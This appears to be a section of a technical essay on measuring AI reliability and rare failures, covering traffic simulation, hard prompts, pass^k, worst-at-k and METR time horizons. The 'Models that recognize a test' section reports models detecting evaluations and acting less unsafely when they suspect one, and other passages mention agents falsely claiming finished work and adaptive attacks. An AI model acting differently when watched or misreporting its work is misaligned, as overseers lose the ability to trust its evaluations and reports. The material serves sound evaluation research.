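The automatic search for new misbehavior has succeeded once. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is weak evidence about whether the search would catch a rare behavior.

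The method's main limitation is that, according to OpenAI, it cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles 100 million messages a day could have almost 500 such failures daily without the evaluation having detected any beforehand. To assess failures this rare, an evaluator has to extrapolate to larger volumes or choose prompts on which failures are more likely.

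### Public conversations as a substitute

Because outside evaluators cannot see a developer's private conversations, the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. Three models each responded to 100,000 of these conversations. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Both figures are higher than the 1.5 above partly because that one is a median, which a few large errors hardly affect. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing.

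An average hides how far off a single forecast can be. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at five models and found that 95 percent of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 should therefore expect a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. Such a forecast can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but it can't show whether a model meets a limit of 20 per 100,000.

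The forecasts were worst for behaviors that mostly arise when a model works as an agent, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll estimate that those errors were about 37 times as large as the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for misaligned behavior overall, and a few rates close to zero may have inflated it. The weakness is easy to explain, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, and 3 percent are a single greeting.

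### Why hard prompts are still necessary

The rate of failures from one kind of request across all traffic is that request's share of traffic multiplied by the chance that the model fails on it. Suppose one message in 10 million asks for help with a biological weapon, and the model helps 20 percent of the time. A simulation with a million ordinary messages has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such request. A test with 500 such requests would show about 100 failures. For a harm this severe, a 20 percent chance of failure is reason enough to act, however rare the requests are.

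But the deployment rate in this example is one in 50 million, not 20 percent, and the evaluator needs to know what share of traffic the hard prompts make up to calculate it. Most hard-prompt tests don't include that share, and developers often pick the prompts because earlier models failed on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on its own set "are not representative of average production traffic," and repeats the warning in its report on GPT-5.6.

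No constant converts the failure rate on hard prompts into the rate in real use. In Williams and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9 percent of hard prompts about graphic violence and 6.7 percent of those about sexual content. In real use, forbidden sexual content was more common, at 110 cases per 100,000 responses against 14 for forbidden violence, so a team that used the hard prompts to decide which problem affected more users would have chosen the wrong one.

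The researchers also fitted a separate conversion for each kind of content, based on three earlier models. The simulation was closer than the converted rates for 6 of 9 kinds. The difference was barely statistically significant, and they had corrected an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

Comparing two models on the same hard prompts avoids the conversion problem, and developers mostly use them this way. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, responded more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests from real use and from people paid to attack the model. Such a comparison can still favor the newer model. If the prompts are ones that older models failed, a new model that fails just as often, but on different prompts, will look safer. An evaluator can reduce this bias by adding new prompts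 that nobody chose for their effect on any particular model.

A high average on hard prompts may also reflect common faults rather than rare, severe harm. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat, and compared that ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. For the 11 models on both lists, the rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This may be because a general tendency to misbehave shows up both in ordinary chats and when the stakes are high. But it may instead be because Petri's overall score depends mostly on common faults, such as invented facts or too much willingness to comply. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. While this remains unclear, an evaluator who cares about one severe harm should report its rate separately from the overall score.

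Attackers find failures that a fixed set of prompts misses, because they learn from each refusal. Even rewording a request can change how often the model fails. OpenAI has replaced an older fixed test with conversations in which the attacker probes, adapts and escalates, and it reports the model's worst-case success rate. Trying another strategy can only lower that rate, so it is an upper limit on how well the model resists attack. The report should therefore state which strategies the testers used and how much effort they put in.

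### Changes in use after release

A representative sample of prompts reflects only the weeks it was drawn from. A new tool, a news event or the start of a school term can change what people ask, and users may give a more capable model tasks they didn't give its predecessor. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes in what users asked may not be the only cause, because OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks. The researchers had drawn their conversations from a long period, and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better.

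A change in the mix of requests can change a failure rate even if the model behaves as before. Suppose a model fails on 100 of every 100,000 coding tasks and 10 of every 100,000 other requests. With coding at 5 percent of traffic, the overall rate is 14.5 per 100,000. If coding grows to 20 percent, the rate nearly doubles, to 28. An evaluator who publishes the two separate rates lets readers recalculate the total for their own mix. Readers can't do the same with quantiles, because the overall 99th percentile is not a weighted average of the two separate 99th percentiles. They would need the full distribution of results for each kind of request.

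Recalculation works only for kinds of requests the evaluator has already seen. For new kinds, the developer has to watch what happens after release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank used simulated conversations to decide which versions of its customer-service agents to try on customers, and based its deployment decisions on live results. Batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes and caught faults such as failed tool calls.

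### Models that recognize a test

If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave differently in each. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of real requests. It recognizes 90 percent of test prompts and never fails on those, but fails on 1 percent of the rest. The measured failure rate is then 0.1 percent, which is ten times too low, while the mean score is only 0.9 points too high, at 99.9 instead of 99.

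Models are good at telling test conversations from real ones when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both. The weakest model gave a random test conversation a higher "test" rating than a random real one about 76 percent of the time, and the strongest did so about 89 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Within each of the three companies whose closed models they compared, the newest model did best.

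Deployment simulation is much harder to recognize as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests and 5.1 percent of simulated ones, but at least 98.9 percent of the conversations in every group of traditional tests. The simulated conversations had begun with GPT-5.2 itself, which made realism easier to achieve than in a real forecast before a release, when the earlier replies come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that the source of those replies affects how realistic a conversation looks. Every model judged Claude's conversations to be more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini, and regenerating up to nine of the final messages did not remove the difference. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI does, but an outsider who tests another company's model on WildChat cannot do this.

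Recognizing a test matters only if it changes a model's behavior, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 percent of the others. Two other open models showed the same pattern. The episodes that raised suspicion may also have had more obvious dangers, which would produce a gap even if suspicion had no effect. In one episode the model suspected a test, reasoned that the "correct" response might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably required completing the task and did it.

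Experiments that edit a model's reasoning give more direct evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar edits changed open models' answers little or not at all. Neither shows what happens when a model recognizes a test without writing it down. Some evaluators already treat recognition as disqualifying. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

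That may be too strict when the task itself arouses suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates such cases from those in which the cause is the test environment, for example a fake file system. If real users will bring the same tasks, the model will be just as suspicious of them, and the test result still applies. Clues in the environment are a more serious problem because they disappear after release. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can measure how often the model suspects a test when given real examples of the same tasks. If the environment is the cause, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes narrowing the safety claim to the conditions the test covered.

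### Tails over users and groups

A tail can also be defined over users. The evaluator scores each user's requests separately, then looks at the users with the lowest scores. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face unfamiliar data, includes an early example based on Amazon product reviews. A small language model predicted each review's star rating from its text. The test covered 1,334 new reviewers, with 75 reviews each.

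Average accuracy was 71.9 percent, but it ranged from 12 to 100 percent between reviewers, and the 10th percentile was 53.8. Chance explains part of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile. With 75 reviews per reviewer, the 10th percentile would have been 65.4 even if the model had been equally accurate for everyone. The other 11.6 points reflect real differences between reviewers, although Koh and colleagues note that some people may write reviews that reveal little about their rating. Training methods designed to protect groups on which a model is less accurate did not raise the 10th percentile.

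A percentile over users suits a service with many users and no obvious way to divide them. When the evaluator already knows which groups matter, reporting the worst-served group is simpler. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) does this in a study of the effects of pruning speech recognition models, which means removing parts of a model so that it takes less compute to run. The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words, and the researchers chose the worst group's rate as their main measure before the analysis.

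Before pruning, the error rate was 21.6 percent overall and 27.2 percent for Black speakers, the group with the highest rate. Light pruning lowered the overall rate to 21.1 percent but raised the rate for Black speakers to 28.1 percent. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement. With the heaviest pruning, the rates were 37.6 percent overall and 51.0 percent for Black speakers. Black speakers contributed 7,799 of the 26,417 recordings, more than any other group, so a small sample cannot explain the result.

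The difference between groups is a less reliable summary than the worst group's own rate. Heavy pruning widened the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points but slightly lowered their ratio, from 1.99 to 1.92, so someone could describe the disparity as either growing or shrinking. The worst group's error rate nearly doubled, which is easier to interpret. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that studies most commonly list each group's score without combining them, which avoids choosing a summary.

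Results for a broad group can hide a subgroup that is served worse. In the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, the gap between dialects widened to 19 points among people aged 55 and over. Finer groups have fewer people in them, but filling them with simulated users could hide the differences the evaluator is looking for. The same study found that language models are unreliable stand-ins for real users, and more unreliable for some groups than others.

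The grader may also be less accurate for some groups than others. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a language model's safety labels differed from those of human reviewers by more than 5 percent in 6 of 10 languages. Before concluding that a system is least safe in Farsi, an evaluator should have Farsi speakers check a sample of the grades.

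## Repeated runs and higher success thresholds

After choosing the prompts, evaluators decide how reliably the system has to succeed on each one. An airline's booking agent may get the same request hundreds of times a day, so a success rate of 80 percent leaves dozens of customers with the wrong result. Evaluators can set a higher standard by requiring several successes in a row or by scoring the worst of several responses. They can also measure how long a task can be before the success rate falls below 80 or 99 percent.

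### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an item has a success rate of *p* and its runs are independent. The probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the probability that all of them succeed is

pass^k = *p*^*k*

With a success rate of 80 percent and *k* = 8, pass@8 is 99.9997 percent and pass^8 is 16.8 percent. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, while pass^8 suits an airline that gets only one attempt at cancelling a customer's booking.

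*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) credits the standard estimator of pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code. It credits pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and makes changes in a company's database, such as refunds and cancellations.

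An evaluator has to calculate either measure for each item and then average the results. If items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the mean is 50 percent, and raising it to the eighth power gives 0.4 percent. The true pass^8 is 1/9, or 11 percent, because items with success rates near 100 percent account for most of the cases where all eight runs succeed.

The formulas also assume that one run does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) requires earlier attempts to leave external state unchanged. If an agent cancels a booking in its first run and nobody restores the database, the second run is a different task.

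Runs can also share conditions that nobody recorded, such as a slow server. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is then at least as high as the mean success rate to the power *k*. Suppose an agent always succeeds on good days and 60 percent of the time on bad days, with equal numbers of each. Its mean success rate is 80 percent, but its chance of eight successes on the same day is 51 percent, rather than the 16.8 percent expected if runs were independent. An evaluator who does all eight runs in one afternoon would see only one kind of day. The paper therefore recommends looking for shared causes when pass^k is far above the mean success rate to the power *k*, before treating the runs as independent.

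### Estimating pass^k from ten runs

An evaluator doesn't know *p*, only that *c* of *n* runs succeeded. The standard estimators go through every possible set of *k* runs and count the share with at least one success, or with no failures:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k estimate = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repeats of the evaluation equals the true value.

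If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs has no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. The estimate of pass@8 is 100 percent, because every set contains at least six successes. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use this example in *AgentWorld* and interpret 2.2 percent as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. That interpretation is too literal, because an agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8 percent of the time.

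The alternative is to put the observed success rate into the formula, which gives 0.8^8, or 16.8 percent. This "plug-in" estimate looks better here, but it is too high on average. The table shows the results for a true success rate of 80 percent and ten runs.

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
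| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all outcomes | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The plug-in estimate is too high because good luck raises the eighth power more than equally bad luck lowers it. The unbiased estimate has the right average, but its standard deviation is 30 percentage points. It varies this much because the sets overlap almost completely when *k* is close to *n*. Any two sets of eight from ten runs share at least six runs, so all 45 sets together provide little more information than one. With 100 runs, the standard deviation would be about 7 points.

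The noise matters less in an average over many items. With ten runs on each of 100 items like this one, the average pass^8 would have a standard error of 3 points, but the plug-in estimate would still be 12 points too high. For a single item, reporting that eight of ten runs succeeded is more informative.

Some evaluators still prefer the plug-in estimate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks called Thinkingbox, uses it because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever there are fewer than *k* successes. But those zeros balance the estimates that are too high, so removing them makes the average too high.

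*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers another way to handle small numbers of runs. It fits a mixture of beta distributions to the success rates of all items together and calculates pass^k, with a confidence interval, from the fitted distribution. For a single beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*, the result is B(*α* + *k*, *β*) / B(*α*, *β*), where B is the beta function. With success rates spread evenly (*α* = *β* = 1) and *k* = 8, this gives the 1/9 above. The method can also estimate pass^k for a *k* larger than the number of runs, but the estimate then depends heavily on the distribution's shape near a 100 percent success rate, which is hard to determine from a few runs per item.

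Agarwal and colleagues' own results show how sensitive the unbiased estimate is to individual failures. They ran a customer-support agent built on GPT-5.2 16 times on each combination of task and simulated personality. On a refund task, pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 across personalities. These values correspond to 14 and 15 successes in 16 runs, so one more failure more than halved the estimate.

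The agent succeeded in all 16 runs on two other tasks, giving each a pass^8 of 1. An agent with a true success rate of 95 percent on a task would succeed in all 16 runs 44 percent of the time, although its true pass^8 is only 66 percent. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero in such cases, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not show the true success rate is 100 percent.

### What repeated runs add to the mean

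*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 45 financial audit tasks, with eight runs per task. In each task the agent completed a spreadsheet from a company's records, and the grader checked about ten points. A run passed only if every point was right.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored lower on the same work as the requirement for success became stricter. It got 95.8 percent of the points right, passed 69.2 percent of runs, and passed all eight runs on 20 of 45 tasks (44.4 percent). The 69.2 percent pass rate is close to the 65 percent expected if it made mistakes independently on ten points.

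If every task had a success rate of 69.2 percent, pass^8 would be about 5 percent. The much higher actual figure means the model is dependable on some tasks and weak on others. But an audit firm could not assume that all 20 tasks the model passed every time are safe to automate, since a model with a true success rate of 90 percent on a task has a 43 percent chance of passing it eight times in a row. Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals still need to review the work. They add that even a passing spreadsheet may contain errors the grader didn't check for.

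Pass^8 can also separate models with similar means. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 65.8 percent of runs, 3.4 points behind Opus 5.5, but its pass^8 was 31.1 percent, 13.3 points behind. The pass^8 gap is six tasks, so chance may account for part of it.

A rising mean and a flat pass@k suggest that a model has become more dependable on tasks it could already do. Milletarì and Kundu compared versions of Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. The mean rose in all five areas they tested, including from 47.9 to 62.4 percent in banking support. But pass@5 showed no statistically significant difference, and pass@20 was almost identical. The training would therefore have greatly helped someone with one attempt at each task but barely helped someone with 20. The trained model also passed 28 of the 104 banking tasks less often than before,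 although some of those changes are probably noise.

### Scoring the worst of several responses

Medical advice can be partly right, so pass or fail is a crude grade for it. Worst-at-k extends pass^k to graded scores. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations by Arora and colleagues, introduced it. The evaluator collects *n* responses to an item and calculates the expected lowest score in a random set of *k* of them. With the scores in order from the lowest, *x*₁, to the highest, *x*ₙ, the formula is

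worst-at-k = Σ *x*ᵢ × C(*n* − *i*, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

where the sum runs over all *n* responses. The weight on *x*ᵢ is the probability that it is the lowest score in the set, because the other *k* − 1 responses must then come from the *n* − *i* above it. If scores are only 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the estimate of pass^k.

Suppose a model gives ten responses to a question. Eight score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0.2. Worst-at-1 is the mean, 0.72. Worst-at-2 is 0.64, worst-at-5 is 0.44 and worst-at-10 is 0.20, the single lowest score. Scores with different values of *k* are therefore not comparable. As with pass^k, the estimate is noisiest when *k* equals the number of responses.

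Despite its name, worst-at-*k* describes responses that are worse than most rather than the extreme tail. If scores vary continuously, about one in every *k* + 1 further responses will score below the worst of *k*. A busy service would therefore produce responses as bad as the worst-at-10 many times a day. A harmful answer that appears once in a thousand responses would have only a 1 percent chance of appearing in a set of ten.

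Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, used the measure on 60 medical cases, with six models each answering every case ten times. Between *k* = 1 and *k* = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialist medical model, fell by about a third, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B fell by about two-thirds. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for *k* up to 3, but about 0.4 at *k* = 10.

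Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1, but its average score was no higher than 0.37 on any of the study's 30 criteria. Its low result therefore reflects weak typical answers more than inconsistency. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT, and the grader was DeepSeek-R1, one of the tested models. Since all six models date from 2025 or earlier, the study is better evidence of how far scores can fall than of how current models rank.

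Crashes and missing answers need their own rule. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyze data, reports the worst of three runs. For some tasks the error has no upper limit, so there is no worst possible score to give a failed run, and the evaluators exclude it. The worst-of-three average for those tasks therefore covers only tasks with a valid answer in all three runs. An agent that crashes on the hardest tasks could look better as a result, so the benchmark also reports how many tasks each average covers.

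### Worst results over random seeds

Some of the variation between runs comes from the environment. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a simulated data service that returned errors and duplicate records. A random seed determined which faults occurred, so every model could face the same ones. The agent had to download the records page by page and submit a clean set. The score ran from 0 to 1 and penalized missing and wrong records.

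At first, the benchmark's software handled the errors and duplicates. Two unrelated open models got identical scores on every seed, so a tail measure could not distinguish them. The researchers then had the models handle the errors and duplicates, and graded the submitted records against the correct set. Each model had 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five tasks.

| Summary of 50 runs | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
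|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Tail mean, worst 20% of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Lowest score | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Share of runs clearing 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost equal means, so the means don't help a user choose between them. A user who needs nearly perfect data would prefer GPT-5, which clears 0.9 more often, while one who can repair small faults but not a total failure would prefer Claude Haiku 4.5.

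The difference in the tail is weak evidence, however. The worst 20 percent is only ten runs, so changing one score from 0.8 to zero lowers the tail mean by 0.08, the entire gap between the models. The ten worst runs could also all come from one difficult task, and the tail mean would then reflect that task more than the variation between seeds.

Examining the bad runs can reveal a specific mistake for a developer to fix, which a low tail mean alone cannot do. GPT-4o, fifth in the ranking by mean, sometimes scored 0 and sometimes 1 on the same task. In 30 further runs, its result depended on how it handled a request for page 0, which did not exist. It solved the task in all 14 runs in which it tried another page number and failed in the other 16.

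### The Princeton study of agent reliability

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to score reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks were excluded because they contained errors.

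Besides running each task five times, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. They calculated 12 metrics:

- Four measure consistency: whether outcomes, types of action, the order of actions and costs stay the same from run to run.
- Three measure robustness to tool failures, changes in the environment and rewording.
- Three measure predictability, meaning how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
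- Two measure safety: how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But their outcomes remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs vary more because those models have more ways to attempt a task.

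Some of the lag behind accuracy may come from how the study measures consistency. For outcomes, it averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The study deliberately counts constant failure as consistent, because an operator can plan around it. But if a new model raises the success rate on a task from 0 to 50 percent, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, even though its pass^k rises.

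This metric depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with an average success rate of *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.64 at 90 percent. In the earlier example of two systems that both average 90 percent, A scores 1 and B scores the minimum. Consistency can therefore rise with accuracy even if failures remain as unpredictable as possible.

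One passage in the study says the measure divides the variance by the maximum possible at the agent's accuracy, but the formula always divides by 0.25, the maximum across all accuracies. Dividing by *a*(1 − *a*) instead would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. With *K* runs per task and a true consistency of *C*, the average measured value is

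*C* + (1 − *C*) / *K*

A task with a success rate of 50 percent has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average and can never score exactly 0, because five runs cannot split evenly. To remove this bias, an evaluator can multiply the average score by 5, subtract 1 and divide by 4. Every model in the study had five runs, so the bias does not favor any of them, but it does shrink real differences in outcome consistency by a fifth. That shrinkage is too small to explain why reliability improved so much less than accuracy.

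The overall score excludes safety so that an average cannot hide rare catastrophes. But the separate safety score is also an average, calculated as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its mean severity. An agent that causes a violation of the highest severity on 1 percent of tasks, and none on the rest, scores 0.99. Reporting safety separately stops good results elsewhere from hiding a decline in safety, but readers still need the number of serious violations to assess the tail.

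One could also argue for looking only at accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep building harder tests. Huang and colleagues' audit supports their reply, since the best model in it failed almost a third of its runs.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

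METR's time horizons involve a similar choice of threshold, but over the length of tasks rather than the number of runs. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the time a human expert needs for the task, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. The analysis that METR published in March 2026 gives the formula. With *t* for the length of the task, *h* for the 50 percent horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve,

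success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if *β* is 1, and about a tenth if *β* is 0.6.

The same analysis puts the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. Uncertainty grows as models approach the limit of METR's tasks, none of which takes a human more than 30 hours. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it also warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

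The 80 percent horizon is calculated from the same two-parameter curve as the 50 percent horizon, not measured separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80 percent horizon, because improvement on those tasks flattens the whole curve, including the part that describes short tasks.

Failures on easy tasks can also distort both the 50 and 80 percent horizons. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it much flatter. METR recalculated the results for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Across a range of reasonable curves, the 50 percent horizon for this model varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80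 percent horizon by a factor of 2.

METR thinks that correcting for errors in estimated task lengths might raise 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 50 percent increase.

### Why METR does not report a 99 percent horizon

Some work is worth automating only at very high success rates. One of the researchers behind the time horizon measure puts the required rate at 98 percent or more for tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The researcher estimates that each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks, while the current set has about 230 in total.

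Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks be broken or wrongly graded. If 2 percent were, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. In METR's formula, an error of one percentage point in the success rate changes the logarithm of the horizon about 25 times as much at 99 percent as at 50 percent.

Extrapolating from the 50 percent horizon requires no new tasks, but it does require an assumption about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple one, a constant hazard, which means the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The success rate is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a task eight times as long has the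 success rate that pass^8 gives for the original. The 80 percent horizon is 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 of it.

METR also fitted a Weibull curve, 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*s*), whose extra parameter *s* lets the hazard change with task length. A constant hazard corresponds to *s* = 1. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an *s* of about 0.5, or 0.7 after its rough correction for errors in task lengths, so the hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if the hazard were constant within each task, for the same reason that pass^k exceeds the mean success rate raised to the power *k*.

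The next table extends four curves for Opus 4.6 to 99 percent success. The 50 and 80 percent figures in the first three rows come from METR's rounded results, and the constant-hazard row starts from a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
| The same curve with one steepness for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 2 minutes |
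| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min | 8 seconds |
| Constant hazard | 12 hours | 3 h 50 min | 10 minutes |

The highest estimate of the 99 percent horizon is about 80 times the lowest, and it is also unclear from METR's tests which curve is right. The version with one steepness for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, but the standard and Weibull curves did nearly as well. A company that needs 99 percent reliability should therefore measure it on its own tasks rather than extrapolate from a 50 percent horizon. METR expects the 99 percent horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, since the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, but a company cannot work out from a growth rate how long a task the model can handle now.

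### Comparison with human reliability

People fail at long tasks too, which makes any fixed threshold somewhat arbitrary. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis of METR's data, proposes measuring a model by the longest task on which it is more reliable than the people METR hired to do the same tasks. With the type of curve METR uses, those people have a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. But their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so they are more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks of more than about four and a half hours.

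With *m* for the model and *p* for the people, the two curves cross at the length *t* given by

log *t* = (*β*ₘ log *h*ₘ − *β*ₚ log *h*ₚ) / (*β*ₘ − *β*ₚ)

The result becomes extremely unstable when the two curves are almost equally steep, because the denominator is then close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5's curve has a steepness of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the human curve, and the two cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people succeeded on 50 percent of 16-hour tasks instead of the 22 percent that METR's data imply, the crossing point would be 36 minutes.

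The higher human success rate is plausible, because METR says the people it hired had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The proposal therefore needs much better data on human performance before anyone can base a decision on its numbers. With such data, it would suit an employer deciding whether a model could take over work that people now do. As stated in the proposal, a fixed threshold is still better when the required success rate does not depend on how well people do.

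## How many samples a rare failure or a quantile requires

An evaluator who needs to show that a system succeeds 99 percent of the time, or fails less than once in 100,000 runs, has to know how many runs that takes. The calculation is simplest when the system never fails during the test.

### After a test with no failures

Suppose a system fails on each run with probability *p*, independently of its other runs. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluator can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every rate for which that chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate that remains is

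*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996.

| Runs, all without failure | Upper bound from 3/*n* | Exact upper bound | Daily failures still possible at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | about 100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | about 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | about 10,000 |
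| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 |

The 95 percent is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this system is safe. A system with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure and so appearing to meet the limit. For 99 percent confidence the bound is 4.6/*n*, so the same bound requires about 50 percent more runs. The table assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the bounds double.

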